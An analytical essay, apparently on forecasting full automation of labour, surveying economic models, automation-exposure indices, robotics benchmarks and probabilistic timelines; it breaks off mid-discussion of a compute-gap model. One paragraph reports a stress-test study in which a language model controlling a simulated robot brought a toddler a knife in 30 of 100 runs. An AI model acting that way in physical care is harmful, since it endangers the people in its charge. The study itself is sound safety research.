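Suppose an insurer pays people $10 to check each of 1,000 claims. Raising the share a machine can handle from 90% to 95% costs $300 and saves $500 in wages. Going from 95% to 99% costs another $2,000 and saves only $400, so the insurer stops at 95%. If ten such insurers share one system, going to 99% saves $4,000 in total and becomes worthwhile, though people still check ten of every 1,000 claims.

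*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* found this pattern in computer vision, across 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. The team asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate each task has to be, and combined the answers with experiments on how much accuracy costs. For firms that build their own systems, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of what they pay workers to do these tasks. When all the firms that perform a task share a system, it typically takes over the large majority of the task.

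Martin Fleming, one of the researchers, concludes that full automation will be limited to "a relatively small number of tasks". The evidence supports this for computer vision at current costs, but it supports a permanent limit less strongly, because the team's results for shared systems come much closer to full automation.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach nearly the opposite result because they assume a different cost structure. In their basic model, the cost of a task is linear in the shares done by people and by AI, so the whole task goes to whichever is cheaper after allowing for risk. People and AI share a task only if their costs are equal or a rule requires human involvement. If the cost of AI keeps falling while the human cost stays the same, the task switches to AI once and never needs to switch back. Whether people keep a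 small part of most tasks therefore depends largely on how steeply costs rise for the hardest cases.

### Weak links in the whole economy

An economy also depends on many kinds of work that cannot fully replace each other. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. Jones's explanation is that output depends on weak links, the tasks that computers did not speed up.

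In models of this kind, the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an unlimited amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, output is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

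where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$. At the start, $L$ workers do everything, spread evenly, with one unit of work each. Output is then $L$. Automation changes this in three steps:

1. Machines take over a share $\beta$ of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. Because $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so the terms for these tasks shrink to zero.
2. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets $L/(1-\beta)$ of them.
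3. Only the remaining tasks count towards the total, which gives

$$Y = \left[(1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = L\,(1-\beta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, output is 100 times its starting level. A factor of ten comes from having ten times as many workers on each remaining task, and another factor of ten comes from the output of the other 90% of tasks no longer being scarce. People could therefore become a hundred times richer while everyone still worked and a tenth of tasks remained unautomated. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the gain is only about 27-fold.

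The result goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where Aghion, Jones and Jones write the exponent in a different but equivalent form. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the result again as a special case of a model in which machines and people can each improve at different rates on different tasks.

The gain is much smaller if displaced workers do not move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of everything software now does, about 2% of GDP, would raise output by only 2% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20% at $\sigma = 0.3$. Neither figure includes any gain from such moves. In the simple economy above, automating a third of the tasks at $\sigma = 0.3$ raises output by 19% if the displaced workers do not move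 and by 78% if they do.

Much therefore depends on $\sigma$. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which in their model should be upper bounds for $\sigma$. They also observe that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computers and other inputs complement each other. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but they did a fairly fixed range of tasks, and the range of tasks AI does may not be fixed.

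The falling share is an example of Baumol's cost disease. When productivity grows fast in one sector, its products become cheaper and its share of spending shrinks, while slow-growing sectors take up more of the economy. Aghion and colleagues describe growth as limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that people do falls towards zero, but workers still receive about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they still do become more valuable.

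Workers may already have kept most of their share of income while machines took over most tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. They got the automation figures by having ChatGPT list tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". One of their main results is that machines' productivity on individual tasks grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation was actually half as fast as they estimate, that gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

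One set of simulations compares two economies that differ only in the last few tasks: people must always do 3% of tasks in one, while machines eventually do everything in the other. If automation continues at its historical pace, output grows at almost the same rate in both for the next 75 years, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than on the old trend. Much later, growth explodes in the fully automated economy and slows to about 0.5% a year in the other. Economic growth over the next few decades may therefore be very weak evidence about whether the last tasks will ever be automated.

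In a faster scenario, machines across the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes more generally that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

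Other economists find bottlenecks less restrictive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks complement each other, the spread of machines to new tasks can outweigh the cost disease, raising capital owners' share of income. Coey (2025) adds that large sectors can change radically while the economy as a whole grows slowly. Many occupations could become fully automatable without much effect on GDP.

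### New tasks

The formula above assumes a fixed list of tasks. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's framework, as Gans describes it, machines take over existing tasks (the displacement effect), but innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Aghion and colleagues note that if new tasks appear as quickly as machines take over old ones, the automated share of tasks could stay constant indefinitely.

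Even a slow supply of new tasks can prevent human work from running out. Suppose that each year machines take over 5% of the tasks that only people can do, and 100 new ones appear. The number of these tasks then settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. If machines take over 10% a year, it settles at 1,000. It reaches zero only if machines can do new tasks as soon as they appear, or if no more appear. An AI would meet the first condition if it could learn any new task as fast as a person, rather than needing years of development for each one.

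The definition of a new task is less clear. Jones and Tonetti find the idea awkward in an economy of weak links, because adding another essential task could reduce output. They instead treat innovations as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. On this view, much work that seems new, such as repairing a computer, is part of the latest method of doing an old task. A forecaster who defines tasks this broadly has a short, stable list, but each task is harder to automate completely because the machine has to handle everything the current method involves.

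### When a competitor automates the last task

All these mechanisms protect an occupation only while at least one task needs a person. In the example of ten equal tasks, suppose that a competitor automates the tenth task too. Its service needs no labour, so it can charge less than any firm that still employs people. If customers see the two services as equivalent, employment falls to zero at every demand elasticity, including the elasticity at which employment had tripled.

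The reward for automating a remaining task can grow as the rest of the job is automated. At an elasticity of 1.5 and constant wages, once nine of ten tasks are automated, employers pay about three times as much in total for the tenth as they once paid for all ten. Imas makes a related point about individual firms. If automating one task costs $10 million and 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the money and still has to employ the worker. If it is the only task left, the same spending saves the entire wage. One reader of the essay concluded that such jobs would become increasingly valuable until they suddenly disappeared, since few firms would invest in automating them until only one task remained.

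For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers, who mainly drive, than about management consultants, who do at least seven or eight different things. Most of the tasks O*NET lists for truck drivers are not driving, but depot staff could take over many of them once no one had to be in the cab. A job is safer the more tasks it has that only its holder can do, and the length of the official list is a poor guide to that number.

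A firm may even automate a task that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several in a row as a "chain". *Economic impacts of GenAI on structure of work* explains that a person then checks only the final output. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a process well, and a person is better at the second. The person spends four minutes checking the first step, five doing the second and four checking the third, a total of 13 minutes. If AI does all three steps, the person spends four minutes checking the result, or eight on average if half the results fail and the AI has to start again. The person's advantage in the second step is too small to justify breaking the chain.

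Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a similar objection to the economy-wide model. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines on all tasks according to a fixed pattern, so researchers cannot choose to work on the bottlenecks. In reality, companies would have strong reasons to work on them, because if workers still received two thirds of all income for doing 1% of tasks, automating part of that 1% would be among the most profitable projects in the economy. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number can grow with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model.

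The large reward for automating the last tasks is a strong argument against extrapolating the historical pace of automation to them, but it does not guarantee that the technology is possible. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* separates two reasons why people might keep working. If computing power has a ceiling, people may keep doing a task because automating it would take too much computing, even though the amount is finite. If computing power grows without limit, such a task eventually becomes automatable, and only an essential physical task that no amount of computing could automate would keep people employed permanently. Competition can speed up the automation of a task that requires a lot of computing, but it cannot help with a task that is impossible to automate.

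## Which occupations remain and what holds them there

Five kinds of barrier keep people in work that machines might otherwise do, but only some of them delay full automation as the surveys define it, which is in terms of feasibility. A barrier counts under that definition if building a machine that does the work better than people and at lower cost would remove it, as it would in roofing. A legal requirement for a human signature would remain even after such a machine was built, so it only delays adoption.

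| Barrier | Occupations where it is strong | Does it count under feasibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity and movement in unstructured places | Roofers, plumbers, power-line installers | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge | Stonemasons, experienced managers | Yes |
| Long, ill-specified responsibilities | Chief executives, project managers | Yes |
| Legal accountability and licensing | Judges, airline pilots, court reporters | No, except for the risk of error |
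| Customers' preference for a person | Therapists, nannies, performers | No, except where people give better service |

Many occupations face several of these barriers, so adding up the shares of employment affected by each one would count some jobs more than once. A nurse, for example, lifts patients, comforts people and must hold a licence.

An OpenAI report by Richmond (2026), *The AI jobs transition framework*, covers 921 US occupations with about 148 million jobs. Richmond used GPT-5.4 to assess whether each occupation needs a person for physical, regulatory or relational reasons, where "relational" means the service depends on trust, care, persuasion or teaching. Richmond then combined these assessments with estimates of how much of the work language models could affect and how much demand would grow if prices fell. The examples below are from a shorter companion article, OpenAI's *Modeling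 an AI jobs transition* (2026).

| Group | Share of jobs | Working time exposed to language models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

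The 46% is not an estimate of the jobs that will remain unautomated, because the exposure scores cover only language models. A robot that could mend a roof would not change them. Many jobs in the other groups also need people, especially in the group that will reorganise, which is defined partly by a strong need for a human worker. Richmond does not say what share of employment each kind of necessity covers, and warns against treating the 46% as permanently insulated.

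### Physical work in unstructured places

One explanation of Moravec's paradox is that evolution had far longer to refine movement than mathematics. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used this idea to score about 19,000 O*NET tasks. The index is meant to capture how automatable a task is in principle, not what current systems can do. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors, with higher scores for work that should be easier to automate:

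- performance variance ($PV$): people differ widely in how well they do the task, which suggests that evolution has not optimised the skill
- data abundance ($DA$): plenty of digital training data exists
- tacit knowledge ($TK$): the task needs little know-how that is hard to put into words
- algorithmic gap ($AG$): the brain has little built-in advantage over neural networks

The score of occupation $j$ is the weighted average

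$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}(PV_i + DA_i + TK_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the weight $w_i$ is twice as high for core tasks as for others. The lowest-scoring occupations were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings and oilfield labourers. Among broad groups, maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest, and management, engineering and science highest.

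The index correlates at 0.72 with the 2023 language-model rubric, although the two used completely different questions. But both sets of scores come from language models, and one of Schaal's three models gave high scores to almost every job with "technician" in its title. The index also has no time scale, and Schaal does not estimate how many people work in the low-scoring occupations.

McKinsey does supply shares. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, compared the skills that each activity requires with technology that existed in 2024, including laboratory demonstrations. They divided US working hours as follows:

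| | Automatable | Not automatable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| Nonphysical work | 44% | 21% | 65% |
| All work | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Almost two thirds of the hours spent on physical tasks could not be automated, compared with about a third of the hours spent on nonphysical tasks. About 40% of US workers, including drivers, cooks, construction workers and healthcare aides, spend more than half their working day on physical tasks.

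### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots have improved a lot since those estimates. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new model for controlling robots, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96%.

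According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line ran, so it is unclear whether the robot was cheaper than a worker or as fast. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, someone would need to fix 40 in every 1,000. A job of ten such steps in a row would succeed only about 66% of the time. The trial also took place at fixed workstations with known parts, so it is weak evidence of how a robot would handle a plumber's work under a different sink every day.

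DeepMind's laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks, with uneven results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The sweeping result is a large improvement, but it would not be good enough for a cleaner.

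*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and was then scored on ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and details. Artificial Analysis reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes.

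This test is better evidence than the factory trial was that a machine could learn a new job quickly, since five attempts is less practice than most human trainees get. But a simulator only approximates how cloth, wet floors and worn joints behave. Ten short tasks also don't show whether a robot could work a full shift, and the test used no real robot that could break down or hurt someone.

Robotics has recently progressed very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve during that year, but it improved greatly in the three months that followed. Two general-purpose language models now lead the ranking,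 ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

Forecasts based on the year without progress on precision would have been wrong about the following autumn, and forecasts based on three months of rapid gains could also be wrong. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Forecasts of general-purpose robots have a bad record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

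Their own experiments are relevant to jobs such as nanny and home health aide. They put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real home. But the results do show that a model's good judgement in conversation may not carry over to physical care.

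Price and battery life also limit the use of humanoid robots. Yee and colleagues put the cost of an advanced humanoid at $150,000 to $500,000 in 2025, and estimated that it would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use. Most humanoids could work for only two to four hours on a charge.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

A stonemason can tell from the sound of a chisel that a block is about to split, but may be unable to explain how. An experienced manager may similarly sense that a project is going wrong. Manuals do not contain this kind of knowledge, so engineers cannot write it into a program and language models cannot learn it from text.

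Schaal found that tacit knowledge doesn't follow the pattern of the other three factors. Better-paid workers tend to have more of it, although their work scores as easier to automate on the index as a whole. Averaging the four factors obscures this difference. A task that scores the maximum of 2 on three factors and 0 on tacit knowledge still averages 1.5, which looks highly automatable even if the tacit knowledge it requires is enough to stop a machine from doing it. Management's place among the most exposed groups may therefore understate how long managers will be needed.

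How long this barrier lasts depends on whether the know-how can be captured in data that a machine can learn from. A model can learn to read scans from millions of examples without anyone explaining what to look for. There are far fewer recordings of what a mason hears and feels, but companies could collect them if the work were valuable enough. The barrier counts fully under the feasibility definition. None of these studies gives its share of employment, but it must account for part of the 21% of hours that Yee and colleagues classify as nonphysical and not automatable. Much of that 21% is social and emotional work, such as a teacher reading a pupil's expression.

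### Long, ill-specified responsibilities

Chief executives, project managers and head teachers are responsible for results over months or years, and nobody can fully specify the work at the start. They have to find out what people want, notice when the plan no longer fits and decide which problems to deal with first. Much of this is missing from official task lists, so scores based on those lists can easily leave it out.

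Richmond notes that O*NET lists only two tasks for software developers that seem less exposed to AI, training users and meeting with management, and that AI can now do both in some formats. Judged by that list, almost nothing is left for people to do. Yet OpenAI's companion article places software developers among the jobs that will reorganise, alongside lawyers and teachers, because someone still has to exercise judgement, understand unusual cases and take responsibility for decisions.

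If a machine cannot keep a two-year project on course, it does not do the project manager's job better than a person, so this barrier is a matter of feasibility. But part of the manager's advantage is access to information that people would tell a trusted colleague over lunch but would not type into a system. If a machine could run the project well with the same information, but staff refused to confide in it, the remaining obstacle would be their preference for a person.

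No study here measures how many jobs depend on such responsibilities. Forecasts of whether this barrier will last a few years or decades therefore have to be based on how well AI systems handle long projects rather than on occupational data.

### Law and liability

Court reporters are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, according to Richmond, but the law in most US jurisdictions requires a person to certify each transcript. Airlines may not fly passengers without a human pilot. Such rules can preserve jobs for decades after machines could do the work, but they do not delay FAOL, and neither does the rule that jurors must be people.

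Rules about who signs off on the work and who pays for mistakes affect only whether an AI is adopted, but the risk of error behind those rules affects whether automation is feasible. Suppose radiologists miss five tumours in 1,000 scans. An AI that misses ten is worse at the job whatever the law says, and an AI that misses only one is better even if no insurer will cover it.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, combine the two in one index. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. The index then follows fixed rules:

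1. An activity scores 0 if failure could injure or kill someone, however capable the technology is.
2. If failure could lead to serious litigation, the score cannot exceed 0.3.
3. A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, following the O-ring argument that one failure can ruin the whole.
4. An occupation gets the average of its tasks, weighted by importance.

On this index, 474 of 923 occupations (51.4%) score below 0.3, and only 41 score 0.6 or more. Cement masons, dishwashers and oral surgeons score exactly 0.

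The scoring rules largely determine the result for dangerous jobs. Gao and Huang found nearly the same ranking under stricter and looser versions of the rules, but the versions they describe change the treatment of lesser risks and keep the veto for fatal ones. An activity can also score 0 because the technology cannot do it. Technical difficulty more plausibly explains the result for dishwashers, and danger the result for oral surgeons, but the final score is the same. A forecaster of FAOL would need to separate the two causes, since a reliable surgical robot would make the veto obsolete.

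Employers may be even more cautious than the index suggests. Gao and Huang had 31 experts rate a sample of the activities. On the activities where the language models' danger ratings differed most, experts in law and management rated the danger 0.35 points higher than the models did on average.

### Customers who want a person

SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 14,245 workers in April 2026 about obstacles that would protect their jobs even if the technology to replace them existed. It estimates that 60.4% of US jobs have at least one such nontechnical barrier. The most common was customers' preference for a person, which applied to 62.7% of those jobs, or about 38% of all US jobs. The other options were legal requirements, organisational constraints such as company policy, and cost.

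The 60.4% does not measure adoption barriers alone, because it includes the cost option. Workers who chose that option were saying that a person is cheaper than a machine. SHRM counts this as a nontechnical barrier, but it does delay FAOL.

These are also workers' opinions about their own jobs. Computing and mathematical workers reported barriers most often, at 78.2%, although they also had the highest share of jobs in which at least half of the tasks are already automated. SHRM suggests that people who use AI heavily know better which work still requires a person, but they may also have more reason to hope that their own work does. Across all occupations, only 5.1% of jobs are at least half automated and have no nontechnical barriers.

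Preferences can change quickly. Customer preference was present in 73.6% of the jobs with a barrier in 2025, and the share was 11 points lower in 2026. The 2026 survey added organisational constraints as an option, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable, but a decline is plausible as people get used to dealing with machines. Changes can also go the other way, as when the Swedish payments company Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service after customers disliked its automated replacement.

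Richmond uses a narrower standard, under which customer service representatives do not count as necessary. AI may already be able to do almost all of a virtual representative's tasks, and although many customers still prefer a person, the framework excludes such general preferences. This choice is closer to the FAOL definition than SHRM's is.

Some paid work would probably stay with people even if machines could do everything better. The reasons differ in whether they would postpone FAOL:

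- Customers value some things because a person made or did them, such as memoirs, live music and pastoral care. This would not postpone FAOL.
- Voters may insist on human judges, legislators and military commanders. This would not postpone it either.
- Some trades, such as violin making and the restoration of antiques, may be too small to repay the cost of developing a specialised machine. This could postpone FAOL, because a machine that costs more than the craftsman fails the price condition.
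- Robots may remain more expensive than people for some building and cleaning work. This would postpone FAOL for as long as it lasted.

Small trades make it especially hard to forecast when the last occupation will be automated. If every trade needs its own machine, the market for one that works on violins may be too small for anyone ever to build it. But a small market would hardly be an obstacle if a general-purpose robot could learn a trade from a few demonstrations, since its makers would already have recovered their costs elsewhere.

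A preference for human workers also protects fewer jobs than it seems to when the machine is much cheaper. Many people who would rather see a human therapist might choose an AI one at a twentieth of the price. The occupation would then survive with far fewer workers, serving the clients who can afford them.

### A few odd jobs or much of the economy?

Yee and colleagues estimated that the remainder was 43% of US work hours, or 35% on their more optimistic estimate. About 34% of the workforce is in occupations that they expect people to go on doing mostly by themselves. These include familiar occupations such as registered nurses, psychologists and firefighters, and average pay across the group is $71,000.

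The remainder is much larger when counted by occupation. Another 30% of workers are in occupations such as accounting and law that AI agents could mostly take over, but Yee and colleagues expect that people will still have to guide and check much of that work. Robots could in theory do almost all of the work of cooks and welders, but not all of it. Nearly every occupation therefore still belongs to the remainder under the strict definition, although machines could already do the work that takes up more than half of the hours.

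The two counts could diverge further. If robots could do all the physical work in the McKinsey estimate, the remaining share of hours would fall from 43% to 21%, but an occupation with one difficult social or managerial task would still count as unautomated.

Occupations not yet automated in late 2026 make up a large part of employment, and a single barrier keeps much of that work from being automated. Automating the work of roofers, nurses, janitors and electricians would require robots with better hands that can cope with unfamiliar places, so one general advance in robotics could make much of it automatable at about the same time. The small trades and unusual responsibilities left after such an advance would have less in common. If each needed a separate solution, the last could take far longer to automate than the rest, even though they would employ few people.

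## Models of how long the last occupations take

Forecasts of when the last occupation will be automated depend on assumptions about how closely the automation dates of different occupations are linked and how hard the hardest work is to automate. Nobody can observe either yet, and modest changes in the assumptions can move the forecast date by decades.

### The chance that every occupation is automatable

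Take 800 occupations, a round number close to those in the US classifications, and suppose that each has a 99% chance of being automatable by some year. If the occupations are independent of each other, the chance that all of them are automatable by then is

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. On average, eight would remain. For an even chance of full automation, each occupation would need a probability of about 99.91%.

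If all 800 become automatable together, the chance is 99%. No forecast for any single occupation has changed, only the link between them.

A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 95% chance that by the year in question someone has built a system that can learn any job, and that without it each occupation has an independent 80% chance of being automatable. Each occupation's overall chance is then 99%, because $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$. The chance for all 800 is 95%, since without the general system it is practically impossible for every occupation to be automatable. If the general system instead has only a 50% chance, and each occupation has an independent 98% chance without it, the individual figure is again 99%, but the chance of full automation falls to 50%. In both cases the chance of full automation is almost exactly the chance of the general system, which can't be worked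 out from the individual forecasts.

Occupations could also fall in groups, each waiting for its own breakthrough. If the breakthroughs are independent and each has a 99% chance, the result depends on how many are needed:

| Separate breakthroughs needed | Chance that all have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 800 | 0.03% |

For most occupations, general-purpose AI looks much more like the top of this table than the bottom. Developers train one model and sell it to lawyers, accountants and programmers, and general-purpose models now lead Playground's robot ranking too. But full automation also requires automating the exceptions. If one general advance covered 750 occupations and the other 50 each needed a separate solution, full automation would require 51 breakthroughs, and there would be a 60% chance that all had happened.

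Strong links between occupations can also delay full automation. If nearly every occupation depends on the same system, a delay in that system delays them all. However strong the links are, the chance of full automation cannot exceed the chance for the least likely occupation. If violin making has only a 60% chance of being automated, full automation has at most a 60% chance.

### Bounded and unbounded difficulty

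Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that a single rising threshold automates all work. They divide jobs into "atomistic" tasks that are much smaller than O*NET's. Teaching economic theory, one task in O*NET, includes recalling the theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and reading their faces. In their model, new jobs recombine these tasks without adding any, so they cannot postpone full automation. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of choosing a goal, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did long before chatbots.

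In Korinek and Suh's model, each task has a complexity $i$, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do it. Machines can do every task with complexity below an index $I$, which grows at a constant rate $g$, so $I = I_0 e^{gt}$ after $t$ years. The date of full automation then depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

In one case complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, the kind of long-tailed curve that economists often use for large fortunes. The share of tasks more complex than $i$ is $i^{-\lambda}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means fewer very hard tasks. The share that machines cannot yet do is therefore

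$$I^{-\lambda} = I_0^{-\lambda} e^{-\lambda g t}.$$

This share shrinks by the same proportion each year and never reaches zero. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, it starts at 39% and shrinks by 1% a year. At that pace it would take about 370 years to fall to 1%.

In the other case there is a hardest task. Korinek and Suh spread the tasks evenly over the logarithm of complexity up to that limit, so the remaining share falls in a straight line from its starting value $s_0$ and reaches zero after $T$ years:

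$$s(t) = s_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

$T$ is 20 years in the baseline scenario and 5 years in the aggressive one. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of these scenarios, calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between them.

The 5 and 20 years come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within that range. Korinek and Suh chose the limit on complexity to match those dates, so their simulations show what would follow from the dates and are not evidence for them. The 1% rate produces economic growth of about 2% a year, similar to the past century, but it gives little indication of how hard the hardest tasks are.

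They expect a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. This is a good argument that some limit exists, but it doesn't show where it is. As they point out, a computer can add two numbers in one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. For some of the last tasks, a machine might instead need far more computation than a brain.

A mistake about the limit matters less if the index grows quickly. If the hardest task is ten times as complex as expected, full automation comes $\ln 10 / g$ years later. The delay is 6.6 years if the index doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, and 1.7 years if it doubles every six months, as the computing power used to train leading AI systems did in the decade before 2024.

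Early progress is weak evidence about whether a limit exists. In the table below, both curves start with 39% of tasks remaining and initially fall at the same speed.

| Years from start | Remaining, with a limit reached in year 20 | Remaining, with a Pareto tail shrinking 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% |
| 5 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 | 20% | 24% |
| 15 | 10% | 19% |
| 20 | 0% | 14% |

After five years the curves differ by about one percentage point, far less than existing scores of how much work machines can do differ from one another. A forecaster would need ten or fifteen years of consistent measurement to tell the curves apart.

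Korinek and Suh also simulate a "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over a large fraction of tasks but leaves an unbounded tail. They suggest that such a tail could persist for legal or cultural reasons. Such barriers only delay adoption, so a forecaster of FAOL should leave them out, and the distribution may then be bounded.

Wages may not stay high even if some tasks always need people. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by more than 18% a year, automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, and wages eventually fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. The tasks left for people are then too few to keep labour scarce.

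### A remainder that shrinks by 20% a year

Even with a Pareto tail, a finite list of occupations eventually runs out. Suppose that each remaining occupation becomes automatable independently of the others, at the same constant, continuous rate of 20% a year. The expected share left after $t$ years is then $e^{-0.2t}$. About 18% of the remainder becomes automatable over a full year, rather than 20%, because the remainder shrinks during the year.

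Half of the occupations become automatable within about 3.5 years ($\ln 2 / 0.2$). Each tenfold reduction in the number remaining takes about 11.5 years ($\ln 10 / 0.2$). Starting from 800, about 80 occupations remain after 11.5 years and 8 after 23 years.

The chance that all 800 are automatable by year $t$ is $(1 - e^{-0.2t})^{800}$. Setting this to one half gives the median date for the last occupation:

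$$t = -\frac{\ln\left(1 - 0.5^{1/800}\right)}{0.2} \approx 35 \text{ years}.$$

The average occupation takes five years to automate, and the last takes about seven times as long. This difference is due entirely to chance, because no occupation is intrinsically harder to automate than any other. Chance also makes the date of full automation hard to predict, and even someone who knew the rate exactly would have a 90% range of about 28 to 48 years.

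The end date is inversely proportional to the rate:

| Continuous rate per year | Half automatable | 90% automatable | Median for the last of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 230 years | 705 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 23 years | 71 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 35 years |
| 40% | 1.7 years | 6 years | 18 years |

The length of the list matters much less. At the 20% rate, doubling it to 1,600 occupations adds only 3.5 years, and replacing the occupations with all 18,838 tasks in O*NET gives a median of about 51 years until the last task is automated.

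These figures depend heavily on the rate staying constant. If it drops from 20% to 5% once eight occupations are left, perhaps because each needs its own machine, the last occupation is automated after about 73 years instead of 35, while the average date for all 800 is only about eight weeks later. If AI instead speeds up its own development and the rate doubles every five years, the last occupation is automated after about 13 years.

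Past data isn't enough to tell which of these is closest. Machines have occasionally taken over a whole occupation, as when electric street lighting replaced lamplighters, but too rarely to estimate a rate. The 20% is an illustration, and a forecaster who uses this model has to defend both the rate and the assumption that it applies to the last few occupations.

### Davidson's compute gap

Compute-based models replace the assumed rate with a measurable one, the growth of the computing power used to train AI. Tom Davidson built an influential model of this kind in 2023 for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software.

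The tail parameter in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). This is the gap between the training needed for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and the training needed for AGI, which can perform them all. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2022. His best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute, and he interpolated to get the requirements for levels of capability between these two points.

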